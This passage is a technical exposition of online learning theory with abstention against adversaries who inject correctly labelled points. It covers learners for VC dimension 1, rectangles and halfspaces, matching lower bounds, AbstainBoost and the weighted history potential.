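In 2023, Goel and colleagues found a learner that doesn't need an accurate estimate and works for every class of VC dimension 1. It relies on a theorem by Shai Ben-David, which shows that all these classes have the same structure as the map. For any *reference function* f in the class, the theorem gives a *tree ordering* of the points. The points where another function in the class differs from f always form a path that starts at the top of the tree and stops somewhere along a branch. On the map, f can be the function that gives every region label 0, and the tree runs from countries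 down to cities and streets. For thresholds, the tree is a single line.

In the map example, let R be the smallest region that the learner knows to contain the address. When a new region x arrives with an uncertain label, the learner does the following.

1. It counts the earlier points whose labels would follow from label 1 on x. These are the regions inside R but outside x, and R itself.
2. If the count is at least a threshold α, it answers 0.
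3. Otherwise, it abstains.

This is a leave-one-out count, except that the learner ignores earlier labels that agree with the reference function (here, all the 0s). Injections with label 0 can therefore only raise the count, so the neighbourhood trick fails.

Suppose α is 33, R is a city, and the learner has seen 50 of its streets, all with label 0. When another street arrives, the learner answers 0. It would have abstained if it had seen only 20 streets. If the answer 0 is wrong, the address is on the new street, and the 50 earlier streets will never count again. Each mistake removes at least α earlier points from later counts, and no point can be removed twice, so the learner makes at most T/α mistakes.

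### Attackable points

To bound false abstentions, Goel and colleagues define what makes a clean point *attackable*. In any set of clean points, a point is attackable if the adversary could make the learner abstain on it by adding correctly labelled points to the others.

At most α points in the set are attackable. Each attackable region with label 0 has a smallest region that contains both it and the address. Let v be the attackable region for which this common region is largest. The adversary can't reveal a region that contains the address but not v, because that would determine v's label. So R still contains v's common region, and therefore all the other attackable regions. None of them lies inside v, since v's label would then determine theirs. They all count when v arrives, and the learner abstains only if the count is below α. The only clean region with label 1 that can be attackable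 is the smallest one, and the total including it is still at most α.

Whether a point is attackable depends only on the clean points, because the definition already allows for every possible injection. Exchangeability therefore applies even though the adversary may react to the clean points. Among the first i clean points, at most α are attackable, and each of the i is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the learner abstains on the i-th clean point is at most α/i, so

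expected false abstentions ≤ α · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T).

The adversary might stop allowing clean rounds once it has seen a particular clean point, which would make that point more likely to come last. Edelman and Goel correct for this in the proof by supposing that clean draws continue after the stream ends.

The two bounds balance when α is about √(T/ln T), and both then grow as √(T log T). For T = 10,000, α is about 33, and the learner makes at most 303 mistakes and at most 323 false abstentions in expectation. With a known clean distribution and the same T, the learner with the weighted potential makes at most 32 mistakes and at most two false abstentions in expectation. The argument about attackable points requires the adversary to fix the target in advance, which the mistake bound for the learner with the weighted potential does not require.

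### Rectangles

Goel and colleagues give a similar learner for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. If the target is again the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and half of all ordinary points lie on the segment from (0.6, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.6), a learner that never errs has to abstain on nearly every new point of that segment.

The new learner answers 0 until it sees a label 1, which causes at most one mistake. From then on, it tracks the smallest rectangle containing all points with label 1. When an uncertain point arrives, it extends a copy of this rectangle to reach the point and counts the earlier points that have at least one coordinate in the newly covered range. If there are at least α, it answers 0. Otherwise, it abstains.

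Suppose α is 190, and the learner has seen 1,000 points from the segment and 1,000 from inside the square, so its rectangle nearly fills the square. The next point is (0.75, 0.75). About half of the earlier points on the segment have a first coordinate between 0.5 and 0.75, and the rest have a second coordinate in that range. The count is about 1,000, which is above α, so the learner answers 0. If the next point is instead (0.505, 0.3), just outside the square, no earlier point has a first coordinate between 0.5 and 0.505, and the learner abstains.

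A mistake means that the rectangle reaches the new point. At least α earlier points then have a coordinate that has just come within the rectangle's range. This can happen only once for each coordinate of each point, so in the plane there are at most 2T/α further mistakes.

Few clean points are attackable. Those with label 1 are attackable only if they are the furthest left, right, up or down, so there are at most four. A clean point with label 0 lies beyond at least one side of the true rectangle, and it is safe if at least α other clean points lie between it and that side in the relevant coordinate. Only the α nearest points beyond each side can be attackable, for a total of at most 4α + 4. (Goel and colleagues count only 2α for all the sides together, but points beyond different sides can be attackable at the same time.)

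For T = 1,000,000 rounds and α = 190, the bounds allow about 10,500 mistakes and 11,000 expected false abstentions, each roughly 1% of the stream. In p dimensions, both bounds grow as p · √(T log T).

### Why √T is unavoidable

In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that the square root is sometimes unavoidable when the clean distribution is unknown. For some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner without that knowledge makes on the order of √T errors, counting mistakes and false abstentions together.

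Their class has the same structure as the map. Suppose T = 10,000 and the map has 100 levels, with every region divided into 100 smaller ones. The adversary prepares the stream in advance.

1. It draws a hidden path at random, starting from the whole map and choosing one of the 100 subregions at each level.
2. It divides the stream into 100 blocks of 100 rounds. In the first block, each point is a random subregion of the whole map. In each later block, each point is a random subregion of the next region on the path. Exactly one of the 100 subregions in a block has label 1, namely the one on the path.
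3. It picks one block at random to be the clean one. The clean distribution is the uniform distribution over that block's 100 subregions. The other 9,900 points are injections.

The stream looks the same to the learner whichever block is clean, so its observations don't help identify the clean block. Each time the learner abstains, the round has a 1/100 chance of being clean, so the expected penalty is 1/100 of an error.

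Now suppose a subregion appears for the first time in its block, and the one with label 1 has not appeared yet. The chance that the new subregion has label 1 is at least 1/100, and it rises as the learner rules out others. Answering 0 therefore also costs at least 1/100 of an error on average. Answering 1 is nearly always much worse. (It is safe if the other 99 subregions have all appeared, but that almost never happens in 100 random draws.)

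A mistake doesn't help the learner later either. It reveals the next region on the path, but the following block concerns that region's subregions, and the adversary chose among those independently.

In an average block, about 44 subregions appear for the first time before or when the learner receives the label 1. Each adds at least 1/100 of an error, so a block adds at least 0.44 errors and the whole stream at least 44. For general T, there are about √T blocks of √T rounds, and the same count gives about 0.43 · √T errors. Edelman and Goel simplify the sum in their proof and state a constant of about 0.2.

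If the learner knew the clean distribution, it would know which 100 subregions of this stream could appear in clean rounds, so it could abstain on all others without penalty. In the clean block, it could answer 0 until it saw the label 1, making at most one mistake. The table below compares the lower bound with the weighted-potential learner's general guarantee for a known distribution.

| Rounds | Errors a learner can be forced to make, distribution unknown | Most expected errors, VC dimension 1, distribution known |
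|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 430 | 50 |
| 100,000,000 | 4,300 | 66 |

The lower bound matches the 2023 algorithm up to logarithms, so for VC dimension 1 the worst case grows as √T when the distribution is unknown, compared with log T when it is known. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1, but the disagreement-based learner makes only about 2 ln T false abstentions on them without knowing anything about the distribution. The hard class needs a tree with many branches. The hard stream is also extreme, since only 1% of its points are clean when T is 10,000, and the share is even smaller on longer streams.

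### Robust witnesses

The learners for VC dimension 1 and for rectangles answer only when a mistake would settle many earlier points. Edelman and Goel turned this principle into a general algorithm.

Their learner assigns a score between 0 and a maximum c to every set U of k earlier points. The score measures how much remains uncertain about U given the labels of the other points, and further labels can never raise it. The potential is the sum of the scores. When a new point arrives, the learner calculates how much each possible label would lower the potential. If one label would lower it by at least α, the learner answers with the other label. Otherwise, it abstains.

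Every mistake then lowers the potential by at least α. The potential can rise only because each new point forms new sets with the earlier ones. These sets add at most c · Tᵏ/k! over the whole stream, so

mistakes ≤ c · Tᵏ / (k! · α).

The bound on false abstentions depends on *robust witnesses*. A set U is a robust witness for a point x if giving x the wrong label would lower U's score by at least 1 or contradict U's labels, no matter which correctly labelled points the adversary adds. On the map, one street can be a witness for another because giving the second street label 1 would settle the first one's label.

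The method requires that any m correctly labelled points include one with a witness among the others. If many clean points were attackable, a counting argument would give one of them a large number of witnesses. The wrong label for that point would lower the potential by more than α, so the learner would answer instead of abstaining. The number of attackable points is therefore at most about

m · (α + c · Tᵏ⁻¹)^(1/k),

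and exchangeability again turns this into a bound on false abstentions. With the best choice of α, both errors grow as T^(k/(k+1)), up to logarithms. Witnesses of one point give √T, which covers VC dimension 1 and rectangles. Witnesses of two points give T^(2/3).

### Halfspaces in the plane

To find witnesses for other classes, Edelman and Goel first used the *inference dimension*, which Daniel Kane and colleagues introduced in 2017 for learners that can request comparisons (which of two points lies further towards the positive side) as well as labels. The inference dimension is the smallest k such that any k points include at least one whose label can be determined from the labels and comparisons of the other k − 1. It is 5 for halfspaces in the plane.

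When points arrive in a stream, the learner gets no answers to comparison questions, but it can track which answers are still possible and score a set by how many remain. If the inference dimension is k, witnesses have k − 1 points and the error bound is of order T^(1 − 1/k), which is T^(4/5) for halfspaces in the plane.

Witnesses can be smaller than four points, because the learner needs only some fact about a small set that determines another label. Edelman and Goel call this fact a certificate. A class has *certificate dimension* k if any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled points contains k − 1 points whose certificate, together with the known labels, determines the label of one further point. The certificate may take only a fixed number of values. For halfspaces in the plane, it has three possible values, because it is a comparison of which of two points lies further towards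 the positive side, or whether they are level.

For example, suppose the origin has label 0, while P = (−1, 2) and Q = (0, 1) have label 1. These labels leave X = (1, 2) uncertain. The halfspace x + 0.8y ≥ 0.4 gives X label 1, and the halfspace −1.2x + y ≥ 0.9 gives it label 0. But Q is a weighted average of the three other points:

Q = ½ · origin + ¼ · P + ¼ · X.

If X had label 0, Q would be an average of P and two points on the negative side, so Q would lie further towards the negative side than P. So if Q lies further towards the positive side than P, X must have label 1.

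The learner doesn't know how P and Q compare. Suppose the target is the first halfspace, for which Q lies further than P. If all labels are correct, the target fits them whatever the adversary injects, so this ordering remains possible. Labeling X as 0 would rule the ordering out and lower the pair's score. P and Q are therefore a robust witness for X.

Edelman and Goel prove that any seven labelled points contain either a pair like this or a point whose label already follows from the others, provided the learner has also seen one point with each label. The learner can ensure this with at most two mistakes. At least four of the seven points share a label, and by Radon's theorem, any four points in the plane split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. This leaves only a few arrangements to check.

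The certificate dimension is therefore 3, and the errors grow as T^(2/3), up to logarithms. This was the first guarantee for halfspaces in the plane when the clean distribution is unknown, but the constants are so large that the bounds in the proof still allow about five million errors on a stream of ten million points. In February 2026, Edelman and Goel listed halfspaces in three or more dimensions as open. The inference dimension is infinite there, although they note that it gives a bound if the points stay a minimum distance from the boundary or have coordinates of limited precision.

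### Attacks on training data with true labels

The result for the plane is surprising because halfspaces are very vulnerable to a related attack. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees a clean training set and a test point, then adds correctly labelled training examples to make the learner misclassify that point. The learner cannot abstain, and it succeeds if only a small share of ordinary test points can be attacked this way.

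ERM's average error stays low because the added labels are correct, but the attacker may still control where the errors fall. Suppose the target interval is empty, so all labels are 0, and the learner returns the longest interval that fits the data. The attacker can add points to every gap except the one around the test point. That gap becomes the longest, so the learner wrongly labels the test point 1. If the distribution is continuous, this attack works on every ordinary point outside the training set. A learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the 1s is safe, because correctly labelled additions can only correct its errors.

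No such choice works for halfspaces, even in the plane. In three dimensions, the attack uses a circle on a sphere. The target labels the circle and the small cap inside it 1, and the rest of the sphere 0. All clean points lie on the circle. To attack a test point x on the circle, the attacker reflects every training point through the line that joins x to the centre of the sphere. The reflected points lie on a second circle that touches the first only at x, and their correct label is 0.

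The learner now has two circles with opposite labels and can't tell which is clean. If the second circle is clean, the target labels that circle and its cap 0 and everything else 1. The point x lies on both circles, so its label could be either 0 or 1, and any learner is wrong half the time. The construction in the plane needs more care. If the data stay a minimum distance from the boundary, learning becomes possible, but the number of examples must grow exponentially with the dimension.

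This attack achieves little on a stream, because the adversary has to inject about as many points as there are clean ones to cause a single error on a clean point. The learner can also abstain on the injected points without penalty. Blum and colleagues left open whether abstention would help in their setting. The T^(2/3) bound doesn't answer that question, because it limits total errors and doesn't protect a particular test point.

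The comparison goes the other way for VC dimension 1. Blum and colleagues show that (2/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples are enough to keep the share of attackable test points below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That is about 600 examples for ε = 1% and δ = 5%. On the map, their learner gives label 1 only to regions that contain the smallest region known to have label 1. The same rule on the hard stream would make about 63 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, nearly all of them on injected points. Those mistakes would not count if the attacker could only add training data, because such an attacker can't choose the test points.

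An attacker who can add at most t examples is much easier to resist. Blum and colleagues split the training data at random into 10t + 1 parts, run ERM on each and take a majority vote. For t = 10, there are 101 parts, so a wrong majority needs at least 51 wrong functions. The attacker can have influenced at most ten, so at least 41 functions trained only on clean data must also be wrong. The method needs d · t/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an attackable share of ε, and for some classes no method can do better.

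Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an adversary who also adds correctly labelled training points after seeing the clean ones, but does not target a particular test point. They measure the learner's average error on new clean points. With n clean training points, ERM keeps its usual guarantee of order d · log(n/d)/n, however many points the adversary adds, because a function that fits all the data also fits the clean part. This guarantee does not help on a stream, where ERM would have to answer on the injected points too.

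Some learners with better guarantees than ERM on i.i.d. data do worse here. The *one-inclusion graph* algorithm normally achieves an error of order d/n. It considers every labeling the class allows of the training points and the new point together, and predicts so that, for any target, at most d of these points would be misclassified if each in turn were the new one. On i.i.d. data the points are exchangeable, so the new point is rarely one of those d.

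Larsen and colleagues give a counterexample to this argument. It uses 2n pairs of points and a class in which each function either labels both points of one pair 1 or labels no points 1. The target labels every point 0, and clean points are always the first of their pair. For each clean training point, the adversary adds its partner. Leaving out a training point now creates no uncertainty, because its partner determines its label. Only the new point's label is uncertain, so the algorithm satisfies its own rule whether it answers 0 or 1. If it picks at random, it is wrong half the time on unseen points. At least half of the clean distribution is unseen, so the error is at least 1/4 however large n is.

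If the adversary must choose its additions before seeing the clean points, exchangeability holds again, and the algorithm's error is at most d/(n + 1). In January 2026, Larsen and colleagues left open whether another learner could achieve an error of order d/n against the adversary who sees the clean points.

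## The best trade-off for every finite-VC class, 2026

When the clean distribution is unknown, the learners described so far each need special structure, such as a tree ordering, the sides of a rectangle or small witnesses. In February 2026, Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. It covers halfspaces in any number of dimensions, which Edelman and Goel listed as open the same month. For general classes, the guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its injections before the stream begins.

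### AbstainBoost

If the learner had enough points it knew were clean, it could estimate the shattering probabilities. It doesn't know which points are clean, so Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, tries every possible guess.

Each guess consists of a set of rounds and a label for each. AbstainBoost runs one *weak learner* per guess, which treats the chosen rounds as the first clean ones. Through the last of these rounds, the weak learner predicts the guessed labels on the chosen rounds and abstains on all others. It then estimates shattering probabilities from the points in the chosen rounds and follows a variant of the level-based algorithm for a known distribution.

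The original version of that algorithm had to recognize probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶⁰. The weak learner avoids this by comparing neighbouring levels. It uses the highest level k for which each of ρ₁, …, ρₖ is more than ε times the one before it (ρ₀ is 1). Then ρₖ₊₁ is at most ε times ρₖ, so by the earlier argument about shattered sets, the weak learner abstains on a clean point with probability of order ε. To estimate ρₖ, it computes the share of all sets of k points in its sample that the version space shatters. Even 1,000 points contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, so the weak learner can detect very small probabilities this way. It also splits its sample into groups and takes the median of their estimates, in case one group is unrepresentative.

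If the guess is right, the weak learner makes fewer than 5d² · log(1/ε) mistakes and at most 18εT expected false abstentions. But the guess has to cover a huge number of rounds. For d = 1 and T = 1,000,000, keeping false abstentions below 18% of the stream would require about 30 million clean points, so the theorem is useful only for understanding how errors grow on extremely long streams.

AbstainBoost then has to combine the weak learners without knowing which guess is right. A simple majority vote would fail, because the right weak learner may be outvoted or may be the only one that answers. If there are L weak learners and a right guess leads to at most M mistakes, each round goes as follows.

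1. Ignore every weak learner that has already made M mistakes.
2. Choose a layer according to how many weak learners answer. The first layer handles rounds where more than half of them do, the second handles rounds where between a quarter and a half do, and so on.
3. Within the layer, discard up to the first s answers of each weak learner. If enough answers remain, follow the majority.
4. Otherwise, pass the remaining answers to a lower layer. Abstain if none remain.

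The third step is there because a weak learner that answers only M times could be wrong every time. If M is 10, a weak learner that answers 1,000 times is wrong on at most 1% of its answers, so a vote among such learners is rarely wrong. The best number of answers to discard isn't known in advance, so each layer tries every number from 0 to s and takes a weighted vote among the resulting predictors, halving the weight of any predictor that makes a mistake.

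There are about log₂ L layers, and each discards at most s answers from any one weak learner. AbstainBoost therefore abstains on at most s · log₂ L of the rounds where the right weak learner answers. It makes on the order of M · T · log L/s mistakes.

The resulting rates are easiest to see without d and logarithms. Set ε to T⁻ᵃ for some number a. A guess then covers about Tᵃ rounds, and log L is also about Tᵃ. With s = T^(1−2a), the discarded answers cause about T^(1−a) false abstentions, as many as the right weak learner makes itself. The number of mistakes is about T · Tᵃ / T^(1−2a) = T^(3a). With the missing factors restored, the guarantee for any a between 0 and 1/3 is, up to constants,

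- mistakes: T^(3a);
- expected false abstentions: d² · (log T)^(5/3) · T^(1−a).

At a = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), apart from the factors of d and log T. For halfspaces in the plane, Edelman and Goel's rate of T^(2/3) is still better.

### The price of fewer false abstentions

Yu and Blanchard also proved that a learner must accept much more of one error to reduce the other, even when the VC dimension is 1. Their adversary uses the same kind of nested regions as the √T lower bound, but it tailors its stream to one particular learner.

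Suppose the learner makes at most A false abstentions in expectation on every stream. The adversary starts submitting random subregions of some region. The learner can't rule out that this is the clean distribution and that every later point will come from it, so it must keep its expected number of abstentions on these points to at most A. It therefore abstains with probability at most 1/2 in at least one of the next 2A rounds.

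Because the adversary knows the learner's code, it can calculate this round in advance. Each region has 4T subregions, so the one the adversary submits in that round is new with probability at least 3/4. The learner therefore answers on a new subregion with probability at least 1/4, and at least one of the two answers, 0 or 1, has probability at least 1/8. The adversary picks the hidden path so that this answer is wrong, moves down to the next region on the path, and repeats.

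This gives about T/(2A) levels, and the learner makes an average of at least 1/8 of a mistake on each. For T = 1,000,000, the adversary can force a learner with at most 1,000 expected false abstentions to make at least 62 mistakes on average, and one with at most 100 to make at least 625. When the clean distribution is known and the VC dimension is 1, reducing false abstentions tenfold adds only eight mistakes to the upper bound.

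For any a between 0 and 1, some oblivious adversary forces either Tᵃ/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 expected false abstentions. The 2023 learner for VC dimension 1 achieves this trade-off up to logarithmic factors with a suitable threshold. For larger VC dimensions, a gap remained between the lower bound of Tᵃ mistakes and AbstainBoost's upper bound of T^(3a).

### Copies of a single point

The learner would not need to guess if it could estimate shattering probabilities from the whole stream. Goel and colleagues had suggested leaving out sets of earlier points and checking how often the remaining labels fail to determine the labels of the omitted points. In the example with regions on a map, the adversary distorted this estimate by injecting new regions. Blanchard and colleagues, who closed the gap in November 2026, point out that the adversary can distort it just by injecting copies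 of one earlier point.

In the earlier interval example, clean points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stream so far contains the 99 points 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, all with label 0. The true value of ρ₁ is 100%. The estimate is also 100%, because a short interval could still give any left-out point label 1.

Now the adversary injects 9,900 copies of 0.50. Leaving one copy out creates no uncertainty, because the others determine its label. Only 98 of the 9,999 points in the history are still uncertain when left out, so the estimate falls to about 1%. The true value is still 100%, because the copies give the learner no new information.

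The number of uncertain points has only fallen from 99 to 98. The estimate drops sharply because it divides that number by the length of the history, which the adversary controls. Blanchard and colleagues therefore use the count itself instead of estimating a probability.

### The weighted history potential

A set of earlier points is *shattered in the history* if the class can give its points every combination of labels while matching the recorded labels of all other points. The empty set always counts as shattered, provided some function fits the whole history. The *weighted history potential* Φ adds up all these sets, with a weight of βᵏ for each set of k points:

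Φ = 1 + β · (number of shattered single points) + β² · (number of shattered pairs) + …

The sum stops at sets of d points because the class can't shatter larger ones. This sum has the same form as the potential for a known distribution, with counts in place of probabilities. The weight β is now small because the counts can be large.

In the interval example, all 99 single points are shattered before the adversary adds its copies. A pair is shattered only if its two points are neighbours, since an interval that contains both also contains everything between them. There are 98 such pairs. With β = 0.1,

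Φ = 1 + 9.9 + 0.98 = 11.88.

The 9,900 copies of 0.50 would lower this only to 11.76.

The learner uses the same three-quarters rule as with a known distribution, so it answers only if a mistake would cut Φ by at least a quarter. This follows Edelman and Goel's learner, but requires a proportional drop instead of a fixed one.

Suppose the next point is 0.505 and there have been no copies. Label 0 would raise Φ slightly, to 11.99. Label 1 would settle nearly all the other points, because the interval would have to lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Only 0.50, 0.505 and 0.51 would still be uncertain when left out, along with the three pairs they form. Φ would therefore fall to 1.33, and the learner answers 0.

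If that answer is wrong, Φ becomes 1.33. Suppose the next point is 0.5075, which lies between 0.505, known to have label 1, and 0.51, known to have label 0. Label 0 would leave Φ at 1.33, and label 1 would raise it to 1.44. A mistake would raise Φ little or not at all, so the learner abstains.

### Growth and contraction

With a known distribution, the potential could only fall, but the weighted history potential can also rise because each new point may form new shattered sets. The mistake bound depends on how fast the weighted history potential can rise.

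Φ grows by a factor of at most 1 + β per round. After a new labelled point joins the history, any shattered set that doesn't contain the point was already shattered, because the earlier history had one label fewer to match. These sets contribute at most the old value of Φ. If a shattered set does contain the new point, the rest of the set was already shattered, and the new point multiplies its weight by β, so these sets contribute at most β times the old value.

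After a mistake, Φ is at most three quarters of what it was. It starts at 1, when the history is empty, and never falls below 1, because the empty set always counts. If the learner makes M mistakes in T rounds, then

1 ≤ (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^(T−M),

and therefore

mistakes ≤ T · ln(1 + β) / ln(4(1 + β)/3).

For small β, this is about 3.5βT. With β = 0.01, it takes 29 rounds of the fastest possible growth to offset one mistake, so the learner makes at most about one mistake in every 30 rounds. The bound uses no probability and holds for every stream with clean labels.

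### Replaying a clean point

The bound on false abstentions uses exchangeability. We look at the history up to and including the i-th clean point. Since Φ doesn't depend on the order of the points, we can remove any point from this history, present it again as the last one, and work out what the learner would do. We call the point *bad* if the learner would then abstain on it.

An oblivious adversary's injections stay the same whatever order the clean points arrive in. Each of the i clean points is therefore equally likely to have come last, and the chance that the learner abstains on the i-th clean point is at most the number of bad points divided by i. (This step fails against an adaptive adversary.)

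In the interval example, after 0.505 receives label 1, only 0.50 and 0.51 are bad. The labels of the other zeros follow from the rest of the history. On 0.505, the learner would answer 0 and be wrong. If all 100 points are clean, there is a 2% chance that a bad one came last.

To bound the number of bad points in general, let W(x) be the total weight of the shattered sets that contain x, without counting the factor β for x itself. Write Φ′ for the potential without x, and Φ₀ and Φ₁ for its values after x returns with label 0 or 1. As with a known distribution, if a set is shattered under both labels of x, then the set together with x is shattered too. This leads to

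Φ₀ + Φ₁ ≤ Φ′ + (1 + 2β) · W(x).

The term 2β · W(x) accounts for the sets that contain x, once for each label. In the example, W(0.505) = 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The right side is 11.88 + 1.44 = 13.32, which equals 11.99 + 1.33.

If x is bad, both Φ₀ and Φ₁ are more than three quarters of Φ′, so the left side is more than 1.5 · Φ′. W(x) must then be nearly half of Φ′ or more. But only a limited number of points can have such a large W. When W is added up over all points, each shattered set appears once for each of its points, which is at most d times, so the sum is at most (d/β) · Φ. Since Φ is at most (1 + β) · Φ′, it follows that

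number of bad points ≤ 2d · (1 + β) · (1 + 2β) / β,

or about 2d/β for small β. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the history or on the number of injections. The chance of abstaining on the i-th clean point is then at most about 2d/(βi), and adding this up over the stream gives about (2d/β) · ln T expected false abstentions.

For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = √(d/T) ≈ 0.0032, the formula for mistakes gives an upper limit of about 10,900. The sum for false abstentions is about 39,000 when each probability is capped at 1. Together, these are about 5% of the stream.

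### Giving older points more weight

The learner described so far already has the right trade-off except for the factor log T in the false abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues remove that factor by letting a point's weight grow with its age. A point that arrived r rounds ago has the weight

β · (1 + r · β/d)

instead of β, and the weight of a set is the product of its points' weights. With the same numbers as before, a point's weight doubles after about 3,200 rounds. The rule for answering stays the same, but a mistake that settles old uncertainties now lowers the potential by more, so the learner is readier to risk one.

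The logarithm came from clean points late in the stream, each of which still had a chance of order d/(βi) of causing an abstention. To get a better bound, imagine swapping the newest clean point with an older one. If the learner would have abstained on the newest point, then after the swap it has the larger weight of an old point, and the sets that contain it make up a larger share of the potential. These shares add up to at most d over all points, because no shattered set has more than d of them. Only a few of the clean points can therefore cause an abstention when they come last. The chance of an abstention on the i-th clean point falls to the order of

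(d/(βi))² + d/i.

With d = 10 and β = 0.0032, for instance, d/(βi) is about 3% at the 100,000th clean point, while the new expression is about 0.1%. When β is between 0 and 1/4, the sum over the whole stream is of order

d/β + d · log(1 + βT/d),

and for the values of β that matter here, the first term dominates.

The change roughly doubles the bound on mistakes, because the potential now grows through ageing as well as through new points. Ageing multiplies a set's weight by at most (1 + β/d)ᵈ per round, which is less than e^β, so the two sources together multiply the potential by at most e^(2β) per round. In the example, the bound rises from about 10,900 mistakes to about 21,500. In exchange, the bound on false abstentions loses its log T factor, although Blanchard and colleagues don't give the bound's constant.

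### The new trade-off

Choosing β in proportion to T^(a−1) gives, for any a from 0 up to but not including 1 and every class of VC dimension d,

- mistakes of order Tᵃ;
- expected false abstentions of order d · T^(1−a).

With β = √(d/T), both are of order √(dT). For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, √(dT) is about 3,200, while T^(3/4) is about 32,000. These figures omit constants, and the second also omits the d² factor and logarithms in AbstainBoost's bound on false abstentions. Including d² = 100 would make that bound larger than the number of points in the stream.

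The difference is even larger away from the balanced point. The table compares the two learners at T = 1,000,000, again without constants, logarithms or factors of d.

| False abstentions | Mistakes, AbstainBoost | Mistakes, weighted history |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 63 | 4 |
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 1,000 |

The new learner also improves on some results for particular classes. For VC dimension 1, it removes the logarithm from the 2023 bound of √(T log T). Rectangles in p dimensions have VC dimension 2p, so their bound falls from p · √(T log T) to the order of √(pT). For halfspaces in the plane, the errors grow as √T instead of T^(2/3). However, the older bounds also hold against an adaptive adversary.

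### Why no learner can do better for every class

Blanchard and colleagues prove a matching lower bound by running d copies of the hidden-path construction at once. For d = 10, there are ten separate maps, each with its own hidden address. One region from each map gives ten points that the class can label in every possible way, and the VC dimension is exactly 10.

For T = 1,000,000, the adversary divides nearly all of the stream into 316 blocks of 3,160 rounds. In each block, each of the ten maps has one current region on its hidden path, and that region has 316 subregions. Each point in the block is a random subregion of a randomly chosen map's current region. One block, chosen at random, is the clean one for all ten maps.

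By the same argument as with a single map, about 43% of rounds each add at least 1/316 of an error on average, whether the learner answers or abstains. The learner therefore makes at least about 1,400 errors in expectation. With a single map, the best blocks for the adversary have 1,000 rounds and 1,000 subregions, so each of these rounds adds only 1/1,000 of an error and the total is 430.

The same calculation gives about 0.43 · √(dT) errors in general. Blanchard and colleagues use rougher estimates and state a constant of 1/1,024. They also prove that if a learner keeps its expected false abstentions to at most A, where A is between d and T/32, some oblivious adversary forces expected mistakes of order dT/A. The upper bounds for the weighted history learner, Tᵃ and d · T^(1−a), also multiply to dT, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by constant factors.

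The lower bound applies to the hardest class of each VC dimension, and other classes, such as thresholds, can be far easier. For the hardest classes, the adversary can force many more errors when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. With d = 10 and a million rounds, a learner that knows the distribution can keep its expected errors to about 480, roughly a third of what the adversary can force on a learner that doesn't.

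### How long the calculation takes

All these results count errors and ignore computing time. To compute the weighted history potential directly, the learner has to check, for each set of up to d earlier points, whether the class can give it every combination of labels. After a million rounds with d = 10, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten points, each with 1,024 combinations. Even for d = 2, there are about 500 billion pairs. The learner also needs the potential for both possible labels of every new point.

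Some classes allow shortcuts. In the interval example, only neighbouring points can form a shattered pair, so 98 pairs need checking instead of 4,851. For classes in general, Blanchard and colleagues expect the running time to be exponential in d.

AbstainBoost is much slower still. Guesses covering only 100 rounds out of a million would already result in more than 10⁴⁷⁰ weak learners, and the theorem requires far longer guesses. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, avoids guessing the clean rounds by building a list of candidate predictors from the whole contaminated history. For halfspaces, however, the bound on the list's length still grows exponentially with the dimension.

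Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a learner for streams can be efficient if each use of ERM counts as a single step, as it does for Rejectron. Such a learner would use ERM instead of searching through all sets of d points, and ERM has good approximate methods in practice.

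## Adaptive adversaries, withheld labels and noise, 2023 to 2026

The weighted history learner makes on the order of √(dT) errors for every class of finite VC dimension. This bound holds only if the adversary fixes its injections in advance, the learner sees the true label in every round, and no label is wrong. Real streams can violate each condition. Spammers watch which messages get through, a hospital may never hear the diagnosis of a patient it referred elsewhere, and doctors sometimes mislabel scans.

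### Injections that react to clean points

The proof bounded false abstentions by reordering the clean points while keeping the injections fixed. An adaptive adversary can change its injections depending on the order of the clean points, and the weighted history learner can then fail completely.

Suppose the class consists of intervals, the clean points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target interval is so short that every point in the stream has label 0. After each clean point, the adversary injects a copy of it. The copy settles the label of the original, so no earlier point is uncertain when the next clean point arrives, and the potential is 1. Adding the new point with either label raises the potential to 1 + β, because the new point is then the only uncertain one. A mistake would not lower the potential, so the learner abstains. It does this on every clean point, making 500,000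 false abstentions in a million rounds.

The earlier limit on the number of bad points still holds here, since only the newest clean point is bad. But because the adversary has copied all the other clean points, the bad point comes last with probability 1, not one divided by the number of clean points. Ignoring exact copies would stop this attack, but the replay argument would still not apply to an adaptive adversary.

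The learners for VC dimension 1, for rectangles and for halfspaces in the plane avoid this problem because injections can't change which clean points are attackable. But each learner needs special structure in its class.

### Reduction dimension

AbstainBoost is another way to handle adaptive adversaries. Each of its weak learners estimates shattering probabilities from its own stored points, and one of them happens to store only clean points. Those points are a fair sample of the clean distribution, and every later clean point is a fresh draw from it, whatever the adversary does in between.

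The adversary can still interfere through the version space. In the interval example, it can inject copies of all the stored points. If a weak learner used every label, none of its stored points would then be uncertain, and it would estimate ρ₁ as 0 although the true value is 1. Yu and Blanchard therefore let each weak learner update its version space only after its own mistakes when the adversary is adaptive. The weak learner with clean points makes few mistakes, so a small number ℓ of labelled points always determines its version space.

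The adversary has some control over which labelled points these are. The estimates must therefore be accurate for every version space that ℓ labelled points could produce, which is possible if those version spaces don't differ in too many ways on the stored points. A class has *ℓ-reduction dimension* D if, for any n ≥ D points, fixing the labels of at most ℓ points anywhere in the domain can produce at most n^D different version spaces. Two version spaces count as the same if they allow the same labellings of the n points.

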